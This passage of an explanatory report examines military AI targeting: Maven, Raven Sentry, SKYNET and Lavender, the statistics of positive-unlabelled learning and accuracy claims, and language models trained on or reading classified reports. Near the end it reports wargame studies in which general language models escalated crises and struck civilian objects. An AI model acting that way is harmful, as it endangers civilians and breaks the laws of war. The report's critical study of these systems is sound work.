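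The death counts also depend on how Airwars judges reports. The Intercept (2020) reported that the group rates a report "fair" if at least two credible sources support it and military action in the area was likely or confirmed. In 2020 Airwars counted at least 71 civilians killed since 2007 in events either rated fair or confirmed by US Africa Command. The newer comparison has at least 104 deaths in just four of those years, so Airwars must since have added cases, raised its counts or included weaker reports. If evidence was easier to find for the later strikes, better recording would explain part of the rise.

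The comparison is only weak evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, because looser rules could have hidden an improvement. It also does not establish that Maven made strikes more dangerous. Maven could also have increased total harm without making any single strike worse. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, and most of the additional deaths are associated with additional strikes.

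### The case for Maven

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", and that the American military was now better prepared to win wars responsibly and precisely. One member of the Maven team wrote that the ten civilians killed in a 2021 strike in Kabul, which did not involve Maven, would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed applying AI to drone video. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot".

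The shepherd's case is the best evidence for their side. In more than half of the cases where the American military accepted that it had harmed civilians in Iraq and Syria, someone had entered the target area. Software that spots a person within a second could help in such cases. In Kabul, a child was visible two minutes before launch, and a good detector might have marked the child on screen in time for the crew to hold fire.

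It would have helped much less with the analysts' misreading of the water containers, because a model trained to name objects would have labeled each one a container. The dispute over Barisha is also about who was in the van, and Maven's detection did not settle that. The claim that AI saves lives is therefore plausible for civilians nobody has noticed, but much weaker for those mistaken for fighters.

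### Learning from attacks

Raven Sentry had a narrower task than Maven and used a different kind of training label. Thomas Spahr of the US Army War College described it in the journal Parameters in 2024. As the coalition in Afghanistan withdrew troops and surveillance, its intelligence staff wanted another source of warning about insurgent attacks. They worked with engineers on a model that learned from past attacks and looked for conditions that had tended to precede them.

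Raven Sentry's inputs were all unclassified. They included weather, calendar dates, news reports, social media and commercial satellite images, along with signs of unusual activity around mosques, religious schools and places where insurgents had gathered before earlier attacks. The model estimated where and when an attack was likely, and analysts decided what to do with the warning. Spahr reported an accuracy of about 70% by October 2020. The project ended with the American withdrawal in 2021.

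An attack is a better label than an analyst's opinion because it happens whether or not anyone predicted it. If the model rates a district as safe and insurgents attack it the next day, the model was clearly wrong. Military records rarely reveal errors this clearly in judgments about individuals. Raven Sentry's developers could check the quiet districts as well as the dangerous ones, so they had far fewer missing outcomes.

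When troops reinforce a town after a warning, insurgents may call off their attack, and the warning will then be recorded as a false alarm even though it worked. Records of past attacks also depend on who was there to report them, so a remote district with no soldiers or journalists may look peaceful because nobody recorded the attacks there. Knowing that the labels were past attacks doesn't establish who compiled the list or whether they counted failed ambushes or defused bombs.

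Accuracy of 70% is also hard to judge on its own. If it means that attacks followed 70% of the model's warnings, it doesn't show how many attacks came without a warning. Insurgents could also change their habits. A model that has learned to associate attacks with certain weather will do worse once fighters start attacking in other conditions, and its developers will find out only after some of those attacks.

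The largest limit is that the labels recorded where and when insurgents attacked, but not who took part. If crowds at a mosque often preceded attacks, the model could rightly raise its estimate for the town, even though almost everyone in the crowd might have come to pray. Commanders could use such a warning to put guards on alert at little risk to the worshippers. Using it to choose whom to strike would also require judging individuals, for which the attack records held no labels.

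## Scoring people by their likeness to known members of armed groups

Raven Sentry rated places, but an armed force can also use software to rate people. It can start with a list of people its analysts have already judged to be members of an armed group, then use the software to look for others like them.

The US National Security Agency worked on such a program, SKYNET, more than a decade ago. Slides that The Intercept published in 2015 describe how it scored mobile-phone users in Pakistan by how closely their calls and travel resembled those of a handful of known al-Qaeda couriers. At a setting that missed half the couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people, which would be about 99,000 in a data set of 55 million phone users. Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, had one of the highest scores. His job involved travelling to meet militants. The slides do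 not show whether the United States ever attacked anyone because of a SKYNET score.

### Unit 8200's ranking tool

In a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, the head of the AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a newer system. The army identified him only as Colonel Yoav. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him as saying that the tool locates "dangerous people" from a list of "previously incriminated people". In the Israeli army, incriminating someone means establishing that he is a legitimate target, so the list records earlier human decisions.

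The colonel said that engineers take the original group and identify its close contacts. They calculate measurable facts about each person, called features, and the software learns which features the known members share. It ranks other people by how closely they match, and the engineers set a threshold. Intelligence officers give feedback on the results, which the engineers use to improve the algorithm. +972 Magazine, which obtained footage and slides of the talk, quotes him in *‘Lavender’* (2024) as stressing that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions".

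Press reports of the talk differ on what the tool did in Gaza in May 2021, during an 11-day Israeli operation. Israel Defense reported that it helped create a bank of 200 new targets, while Ynet reported that it picked out the leaders of Hamas rocket units from a large pool of known militants. This difference matters because a tool that searches a whole population can pick a civilian, while one that searches only known militants will at worst pick a less important militant. Unit 8200 also updated the system about 150 times during the operation, or nearly 14 times a day, so the results of an accuracy test might not hold for the version in use a day later.

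A 2021 book on building a "target machine" suggests raising a person's score for features such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. +972 Magazine identified its author as the commander of Unit 8200. The book does not name any real system, but if a model did use such features, war could make them misleading. Families who flee bombing move often and lose or swap their phones, so a model built in peacetime would start giving higher scores to refugees.

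### Learning without negative examples

Ordinary supervised learning needs examples of both members and non-members. An army may have a list of people it believes are members, but it has little reason to list people it has confirmed are not. Everyone missing from the list of members is unlabelled, and some of them are members whom nobody has found. Computer scientists call training a model on such data "learning from positive and unlabelled examples".

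The problem also occurs in biology. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, wanted to add missing entries to a database of proteins that help carry signals across cell membranes. They wrote that a biologist asked for proteins that do not do this could only answer "all other proteins".

A common way round the problem, which *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) describes, is to treat every unlabelled example as a negative and train a model to tell the two sets apart. The model then estimates the wrong thing, which is the chance that a person is on the list. Elkan and Noto proved that a simple correction can turn this into the chance that he is a member. If *x* stands for a person's features, then

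P(listed | *x*) = P(listed | member, *x*) · P(member | *x*) = *c* · P(member | *x*)

The first equality holds only if the list contains no non-members. The second holds only if every member had the same chance, *c*, of being listed, whatever his features.

If the army has listed one in five members, *c* is 20%. If half the people with a certain set of features are members, 10% of the people with those features will be on the list. Dividing 10% by 20% gives the correct figure, 50%. Engineers do not need *c* to rank people, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged, but they do need it to choose a sensible threshold. In this example, a score of 10% means an even chance of membership and the highest possible score is 20%, so a threshold of 50% would flag nobody.

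Elkan and Noto estimated *c* by averaging the model's scores for listed examples kept out of training. In a test with artificial data, they labelled 20% of the positive examples, and the method estimated *c* at 19.3%. They also tested it on 2,453 listed proteins and 4,906 unlabelled ones. They had already checked the unlabelled proteins by hand and found 348 that belonged on the list, so they could verify the results.

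The estimate of *c* is exact only if the features of a listed example leave no doubt that it is positive. That may be nearly true of some proteins, but fighters and civilians in the same town share many features. In the group where half the people are members and 10% are on the list, the listed people's average score is 10%. An engineer who used this as *c* and divided the scores by it would conclude that everyone in the group was a member. When members and non-members look alike, the estimate of *c* is too low and the estimated risk is too high.

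### Members who were easy to find

Armies identify members of armed groups through intercepted calls, captured papers and neighbours who inform on them, so their lists are not random samples of the membership. For example, if members who call often were ten times as likely to be listed as other members, the list would overrepresent frequent callers.

| | People | Members | Members on the list | True risk | Risk after dividing by *c* |
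|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent callers | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 6.2% |
| People who rarely call | 100,000 | 6,000 | 300 | 6% | 1.8% |

The army has listed 1,300 of the 8,000 members, so the average *c* is about 16%. After the correction, the model rates frequent callers as more than three times as likely to be members as people who rarely call, when they are actually a third as likely. The estimated risks still add up to 8,000, the true number of members, so a total that matches other intelligence estimates is not evidence that the system has found the right people.

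The remedies researchers have proposed for this problem need information that an army may not have. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, current methods either require an estimate of each positive example's chance of being labelled or make overly restrictive assumptions about how labelling works. To estimate that chance for members who avoid phones, analysts would need some other way to find a fair sample of them.

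### Non-members on the list

The formula also fails if the list includes people who are not members. Suppose an army is looking for 20,000 fighters, who have the same features as 20,000 civilians. It has listed 2,000 of the fighters, so *c* is 10%. It has also listed 200 of the 2,500 local civil defence workers, who run rescue and fire services and have a recognisable pattern of calls. The list therefore includes 5% of the 40,000 people with the fighters' features and 8% of the civil defence workers. Dividing by *c* correctly gives the first group a 50% chance of membership, but it gives the civil defence workers an 80% chance, although none of them are fighters.

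Engineers could sometimes notice such a mistake. If the army had listed 500 of the civil defence workers, the corrected figure would be 200%, which is impossible, so one of the assumptions must be false. A figure of 80% is possible, so it would not reveal the mistake. This is a systematic label error, and a longer list compiled in the same way would contain it too.

### What officers told reporters about Lavender

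Lavender is the best-known system reported to work this way. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. He published their accounts in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, and shared them beforehand with The Guardian. All six officers were anonymous, and some of the main claims were better supported than others.

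| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender played a central role in the war | All six officers |
| At one stage it listed as many as 37,000 people | Four officers |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one low-ranking target | Two officers |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender |
| Checking a name took about 20 seconds | One senior officer, "B." |
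| A test had found Lavender 90% accurate | Sources whose number neither outlet gives |

+972 Magazine reported that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) notes that the accounts do not specify what kinds of data the program was trained on or how it reached its ratings.

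After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. B. said the army did not know who the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. If so, the original list probably included a much larger share of the senior members than of the junior ones, whom Lavender had to find. That would violate the assumption that every member was equally likely to be listed.

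The source who had worked with the training team said it used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, to include employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He argued that even someone who thought these employees deserved to die should object to training Lavender on their data, because it would lead the system to select civilians with similar communication patterns.

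The definition could also change after training. B. said the number of targets depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When officers defined the term broadly, the machine flagged police officers and civil defence workers. They also lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. The pressure for more targets may have come from the top of the government. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. The chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. The chief of staff said the army did not have that many approved targets.

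Officers also described errors that better training data would not have prevented. Lavender sometimes marked a man who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a militant's old phone. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. The army could then bomb the new owner's home because of a rating that was correct for the previous owner.

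According to the sources, officers checked only that the target was a man before approving a strike on a suspected junior militant. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If each name took a full working day, 100 officers would need 370 working days.

Some of the sources defended the system. One said checking a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right, since models of people's judgments have often proved more accurate than the people themselves. But neither outlet reports how often officers made mistakes when they incriminated people by hand, so their error rate can't be compared with Lavender's.

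The sources disagreed about how long this lasted. Some said the army began to adopt Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war, while an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking programs a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. Several thousand people may therefore have been at risk for a short time, or tens of thousands for much longer.

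### The military's account

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected much of this. In a statement, it described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who might be one, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

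The two accounts differ partly in wording. A database can hold ratings, and the military can have a rule requiring an independent check while officers spend 20 seconds on each name. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The military's denial of any predictive system is harder to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's public talk, given a year before the controversy, about a tool that ranked people by their likeness to known militants. The military could reply that the tool only made suggestions, or that it was not Lavender. But the evidence for such a tool is his own public account, while the details of Lavender's training list, error rate and checks depend on anonymous sources.

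Later work has added more testimony than documents. Abraham and Szor's *‘NAZA’* (2026) describes their film, which is based on interviews with 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The film widens the range of witnesses, although Abraham also reported the original story and had already published some of the testimony. In *‘Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system’* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says that Lavender learns from positive and unlabelled examples. He cites journalists' investigations for the data it uses, so he does not independently confirm their findings.

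Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that the organisation sent the Israeli military detailed questions about its digital tools in May 2024 and had received no reply some months later. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

### Ninety per cent of what?

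The reported accuracy of 90% could mean several things. Take a population of 1,000,000 people, 20,000 of whom are members of an armed group. A test catches 90% of the members, which is 18,000 people, and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, which is 19,600. It flags 37,600 people in all, and 52% of them are not members. (The total is close to Lavender's 37,000 only by coincidence.)

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
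|---|---|---|
| Members the test catches | 18,000 of 20,000 | 90% |
| Non-members it clears | 960,400 of 980,000 | 98% |
| People it classifies correctly | 978,400 of 1,000,000 | 97.8% |
| Flagged people who are members | 18,000 of 37,600 | 48% |

Someone could truthfully describe this test as 90%, 98% or 48% accurate. The overall figure of 97.8% is the least useful, because a test that flagged nobody would score 98%. For a person on the list of targets, the last row matters most, and it depends heavily on how rare members are. If half the people in a group were members, 98% of those the same test flagged would be members.

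Checking that the target is male would help only a little. If all the members are men and half of the wrongly flagged people are women, the check removes 9,800 women and leaves 27,800 men, 35% of whom are not members.

+972 Magazine reports that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred targets that Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If so, the figure belongs in the last row, and about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been marked in error. To match that 90%, the test in the example would have to flag only 2,000 non-members, or 0.2% of them instead of 2%. The Guardian reports more loosely that Unit 8200 sampled Lavender's "predictions", which could include people it had cleared. Neither account gives the share of militants that Lavender missed.

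A random sample of 300 would put the true figure between about 87% and 93%, so the sample size is a minor concern. The evidence and definition the staff used to check each name matter more. If they used the same intercepted calls and loose definition of an operative as the training team, they would have approved many of the same mistakes.

The definition alone could make a large difference to the accuracy figure. Suppose that of 100 people the system marks, 70 are fighters, 20 are police or civil defence workers, and 10 have no connection to Hamas. The system is 90% accurate if the definition covers anyone affiliated with Hamas, but 70% accurate if it covers only the military wing. +972 Magazine uses both descriptions, reporting that the test measured "affiliation with Hamas" but also that the other 10% were not members of the military wing.

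The figure would also no longer hold at a lower threshold, because people further down the ranking resemble the known members less, so a larger share of them will be civilians. If 10% of the first 20,000 names were wrong and 40% of the next 17,000, then 24% of the full 37,000 would be wrong. The army would have needed a new sample each time it moved the threshold, but the published accounts mention only one sample.

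### Checking the total against other lists

Before the war, the United States and Israel estimated that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members, according to The Guardian. Lavender's figure of 37,000 is higher, but it also covered Islamic Jihad.

A later Israeli list is longer still. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports May 2025 figures from an intelligence database that named 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the two groups' military wings. Sources said the names came from the groups' own captured documents, which the reporters could not verify. The army confirmed that the database existed and did not dispute the figures at first, but three weeks later it called them incorrect.

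If the documents are genuine, they would make a better starting list than one built from intercepted calls, since the groups presumably knew who their members were. They would also allow a better test of Lavender than comparing totals, because someone with access to both lists could count how many of Lavender's 37,000 names appear among the 47,653 in the documents. Nobody has published that count. A name missing from the documents would not prove that Lavender was wrong, because documents can be lost or out of date, and American intelligence believed that Hamas had recruited 15,000 people during the war.

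The database recorded about 8,900 of the listed people as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. The 83% in the headline is the share of the dead who were not among those 8,900. It includes relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on other people, and everyone killed in attacks that did not involve Lavender, so it does not measure Lavender's error rate.

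Field commanders had reported far more dead militants. An older army estimate, which was not based on a list of names, put the number at around 17,000. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". An officer testified that his battalion had killed about 100 people in Rafah, all but two of them unarmed, and recorded them all as terrorists. If engineers added the dead from such reports to a starting list, the next model would flag people who resembled them.

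## Language models that learn from or read military reports

Lavender reportedly learned from lists of people, but armed forces record much of their reasoning in prose. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can take in this prose without anyone first turning it into labels.

A language model can use the text of military reports in two ways. In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting that text. In retrieval, the weights stay the same, and when someone asks a question, separate software finds relevant reports and gives their text to the model along with the question.

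*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes retrieval with the example of an analyst who wants to know how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system first searches a private library of classified reports, indexed by meaning as well as by keyword. It then sends the passages it finds to a commercial language model on a secure server, which uses them to write an answer. Such systems often erase the question and answer when the session ends.

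Intelligence agencies have favoured retrieval mainly because it protects secrets. With retrieval, an analyst who works on Iraq can search only the Iraq library. A single model trained on every agency's files might reveal the name of an informant in China if asked the right question. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much", but a model given too little can't do its job.

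### When a report turns out to be wrong

The choice also affects how staff can correct mistakes. In Kabul in 2021, analysts mistook the home of an aid worker's boss for an ISIS-K compound. If a report with that claim is in a retrieval library, staff can delete it or attach a correction once an inquiry finds the mistake, and the next person who asks about the house will get an answer based on the corrected library.

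That works only if staff find every copy. Other reports may have repeated the claim, and a search by meaning will return those too, so one mistake looks like several independent sources. If the inquiry's findings are in a library the analyst isn't cleared to search, the system will retrieve the original report without the correction. And if the system erases each session, nobody can trace who received the wrong answer before the correction and may still be relying on it.

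A bad report cannot simply be deleted from a trained model, because training spreads its influence across a huge number of weights, which also hold what the model learned from everything else. The surest remedy is to return to a copy of the model saved before it saw the reports and retrain it without the bad one. Developers who started from a finished commercial model would need to repeat only the last stage of training, but an armed force that corrected reports every week would have to keep repeating it.

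Developers can also train the model further on the correction or use machine unlearning, which alters the model's weights to suppress the false claim. Either method may fix the answer to a direct question without changing other conclusions that depended on the false claim. The model might correctly name the owner of the house but still describe a driver who stopped there as suspicious. It might also repeat the false claim when someone words the question differently.

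| | Report in a library | Report in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| How to correct it | Delete it or attach a correction | Retrain without it, or alter the weights |
| When the correction takes effect | At the next search | When the new version replaces the old one |
| What may remain | Copies, summaries and quotations in other reports | Related claims and habits of interpretation |
| How to check | Search the library | Ask the model many different questions |

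One bad answer in the last check is enough to prove that a mistake is still there, but a run of good answers doesn't prove that it is gone.

Staff could combine the two methods by using a search to find the correction and give it to a trained model each time someone asks about the house. If the search finds the correction, the model will often follow it. But there will be no correction to find for a similar house that nobody has investigated.

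### Learning to write like an analyst

Training on reports passes on more than individual facts. A language model learns by predicting text one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of a word. At every position it gives a probability to each possible next piece, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σ log P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

where *w*ₜ is the piece that the writer actually used and the others are the pieces before it. The penalty is large when the model gave a low probability to what the writer wrote. Whether the writer was right does not enter the formula.

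Suppose 100 reports describe someone shutting a gate after a car drives in. In 70 of them the writer then calls the house a "likely staging location", and in the other 30 the writer attaches no importance to the gate. If a language model trained on these reports gives the first continuation a probability of *q*, its average penalty is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* is 0.7. If only ten of the 70 houses were staging locations, the penalty is still smallest at 0.7, so the model learns the analysts' assumption about gates along with their vocabulary.

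Inquiries would help less than one might hope. If they exposed five of the 60 mistakes and engineers replaced those five reports, *q* would fall only to 0.65. If engineers added the inquiries' findings but left the original reports in place, *q* might hardly move. (A real model would use much more of each report than the gate, so it could partly separate the cases if the writers had recorded facts that distinguished them.)

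A model trained on reports also learns where analysts tend to write "possibly", "likely" or "with high confidence". These expressions are easy to confuse with the model's own probabilities. A model may give the word "possibly" a probability of 95%, which means that a writer would almost certainly choose that word there, not that the claim is 95% likely to be true. If analysts wrote "highly likely" about 100 houses and were right about 60, the model will tend to use the phrase in similar cases, and a commander who takes it to mean nine in ten will overestimate the likelihood, just as he did when reading the analysts' reports.

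A model would also learn to omit doubts that are missing from its training records. If it were trained on records like the Uruzgan radio log, it would learn to write confident reports that leave out the children.

Retrieval does not remove these problems, but an analyst's suspicion then affects only the answers that draw on that analyst's report, and the officer can open the report and see who wrote it. If the model was trained on the report, the same suspicion could affect an answer about a different car in a different country, and the officer would have no report to check.

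There is still a reasonable case for training. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that a model trained on classified data could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past ones the public never heard of. Such a model might also be more consistent than a tired analyst, as Goldberg's models were more consistent than the psychologists. If the training data included enough inquiries into mistakes, an officer could ask the model for innocent explanations of what a drone had filmed. How well that would work depends on how many mistakes have been investigated, and nobody has investigated most strikes.

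### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing this kind of training. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, AI companies would make special military versions of their models by training copies on classified data, in data centres accredited for secret work. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

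Models from major companies were already running on classified networks, where they answered questions and helped to analyse targets in Iran, but they were not trained on the data there. Under the plan, they would be trained on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. MIT Technology Review called the plan the first known indication that the makers of language models might train directly on classified data.

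The official said that the Pentagon would first test how well models performed on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. That is a sensible way to try out the system, but a weak test of how models handle the assessments, because objects in an image are easier to check than judgments about who was hostile. A model could do very well on the images and still learn the mistakes in the assessments.

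Experts' public warnings were about leakage. Engadget reported that Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department used one model, staff could receive information they had no clearance to see. Giving each office its own model would reduce that risk, but it would not make the reports more accurate, and each model would learn from a narrower set of them.

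Later announcements have mostly been about using models rather than training them. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies on 1 May 2026 to put their AI on classified networks. According to the announcement, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), the models would "streamline data synthesis" and help troops make decisions.

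*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. It draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that included military intelligence and automated decision-making, and these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

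For unclassified work, the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT keeps users' data within its own environment and does not use it to train the models, according to Fortune (2026).

Some military models have had extra training or adjustment. In 2024, the data company Scale AI produced Defense LLaMA by further training a general model from Meta, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes newer models as "military-tuned". Tuning can mean many things, such as teaching a model military abbreviations or making it less likely to refuse a request. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for fewer refusals. Tuned models are therefore not evidence that a company has trained one on strike reports, and it is unclear from the public record whether the March plan has gone ahead.

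### The models inside Maven

Besides image recognition, Maven Smart System includes language models, which run through a layer of Palantir's software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, lists tools including Maven Threads, which works with documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio, which provides assistants equipped with the organisation's own information. A former Maven official told Manson that language models could take in thousands of image detections, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

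Most of these uses involve reading, and in the Iran war they went well beyond summarizing. Maven, combined with Anthropic's model Claude, sifted classified data and suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

Claude was Maven's language model until 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on military use. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) says the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and had to move to other models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster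 than both, Vincent reported.

As of late 2026, Maven's users have ChatGPT and Grok, though Michael did not say which versions. The department as a whole also uses models from Google and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave that list in October, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). He added that application builders choose their own models and that replacing Claude had no operational impact.

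Retrieval makes it much easier to change models quickly, because the new model can read the same library of reports. If the Pentagon had trained Claude on those reports, it would have had to train the replacement too. But two models may give different answers from the same library. For example, one might keep an analyst's "possibly" in a summary and another might drop it. Michael compared the models by speed and by what users liked, and neither measures how well a model preserves an analyst's uncertainty.

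Sankar also rejected the idea that AI picks the targets, and described targeting as a process. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours, or about 14 seconds per strike. That may be enough time to match a weapon to a target if other staff have already examined the evidence, but it is too little to open the reports behind the target. Being able to open those reports is the main protection that retrieval offers over training.

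### General models in simulated wars

Researchers testing language models in military roles have mostly studied the models' decisions, not how they handle reports. In wargame experiments in 2024, models playing national leaders tended to escalate conflicts. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined the choice of targets in 90 simulated crises, each lasting several turns, with three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

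He used four measures. The Civilian Target Rate tracks attacks on civilian objects to test compliance with the legal principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell civilian objects from military ones. The Dual-use Target Rate does the same for objects with both civilian and military uses. The other two measures are the average and maximum "simulated non-combatant casualty value", a figure for the civilian harm that a model accepted.

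All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and a casualty value of 28.4, compared with 0.90 and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the simulations, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after the first few turns would have made the models look more restrained than they were.

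Drinkall set the crises in three regions to test whether a model accepts more harm to civilians in one region than in another. His main results are about differences between models and between early and late turns. He concluded that choosing a model also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept, which gives some reason to doubt that an army can swap models without consequences.

The numbers themselves should not be applied to Maven. The three models are old, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The models also chose actions in an invented crisis, whereas an officer using Maven may only want a summary of a target folder. Most importantly for the question of inherited error, these were general models, and nobody has shown that their developers trained them on strike records, so their attacks on civilian objects can't be blamed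 on analysts' past mistakes.

The benchmark could still help measure the effect of training on such records. Testers could run the same crises many times with a general model and with a copy trained on strike reports. If the copy attacked civilian objects more often, the extra training would be the likely cause. Testing a second copy trained on ordinary military manuals would help show whether the effect came from the strike reports specifically.

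## Human review, and how outputs return to the data

The usual proposed safeguard against inherited error is to have a person approve each recommendation, which protects civilians only if that person can tell when the software is wrong. Reviewers can fail through automation bias or through algorithm aversion (rejecting a correct recommendation because it came from software).

### An experiment with cadets

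In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025, after the director of a compulsory international relations course invited 529 of its students. The public sample came from an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only people from that experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

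Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. They answered first in each round. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described the source as extensively tested or still being tested.

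The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
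| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The AI misled cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. The public's practice scores were little better than chance, but the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for those scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and trust in it. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still being tested, while the public changed theirs almost equally often for both.

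Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Their earlier experiment found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, so they may have been past the riskiest stage.

The figures for algorithm aversion are probably too high. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals do not match this. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would have had about 524 AI rounds, and the results table lists 516. The total therefore seems to include nearly every AI round, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and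 changed nothing would then count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

### What a reviewer has to check against

The experiment suggests that human review can work when reviewers see the evidence and know how to interpret it. Most cadets resisted bad advice even though they had at most 10 seconds for their first answer. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think that report was probably wrong. The cadets could resist bad advice because the three features were on the screen and they had a guide to what the features meant. An officer who sees a score beside a man's name has no such guide to whether the man is a fighter.

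The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation. Someone using Maven sees the yellow box first and may never form an independent opinion. An armed force could have reviewers record their own judgment before the software shows its recommendation, as in the experiment, but this would sacrifice some of the speed for which it bought the software.

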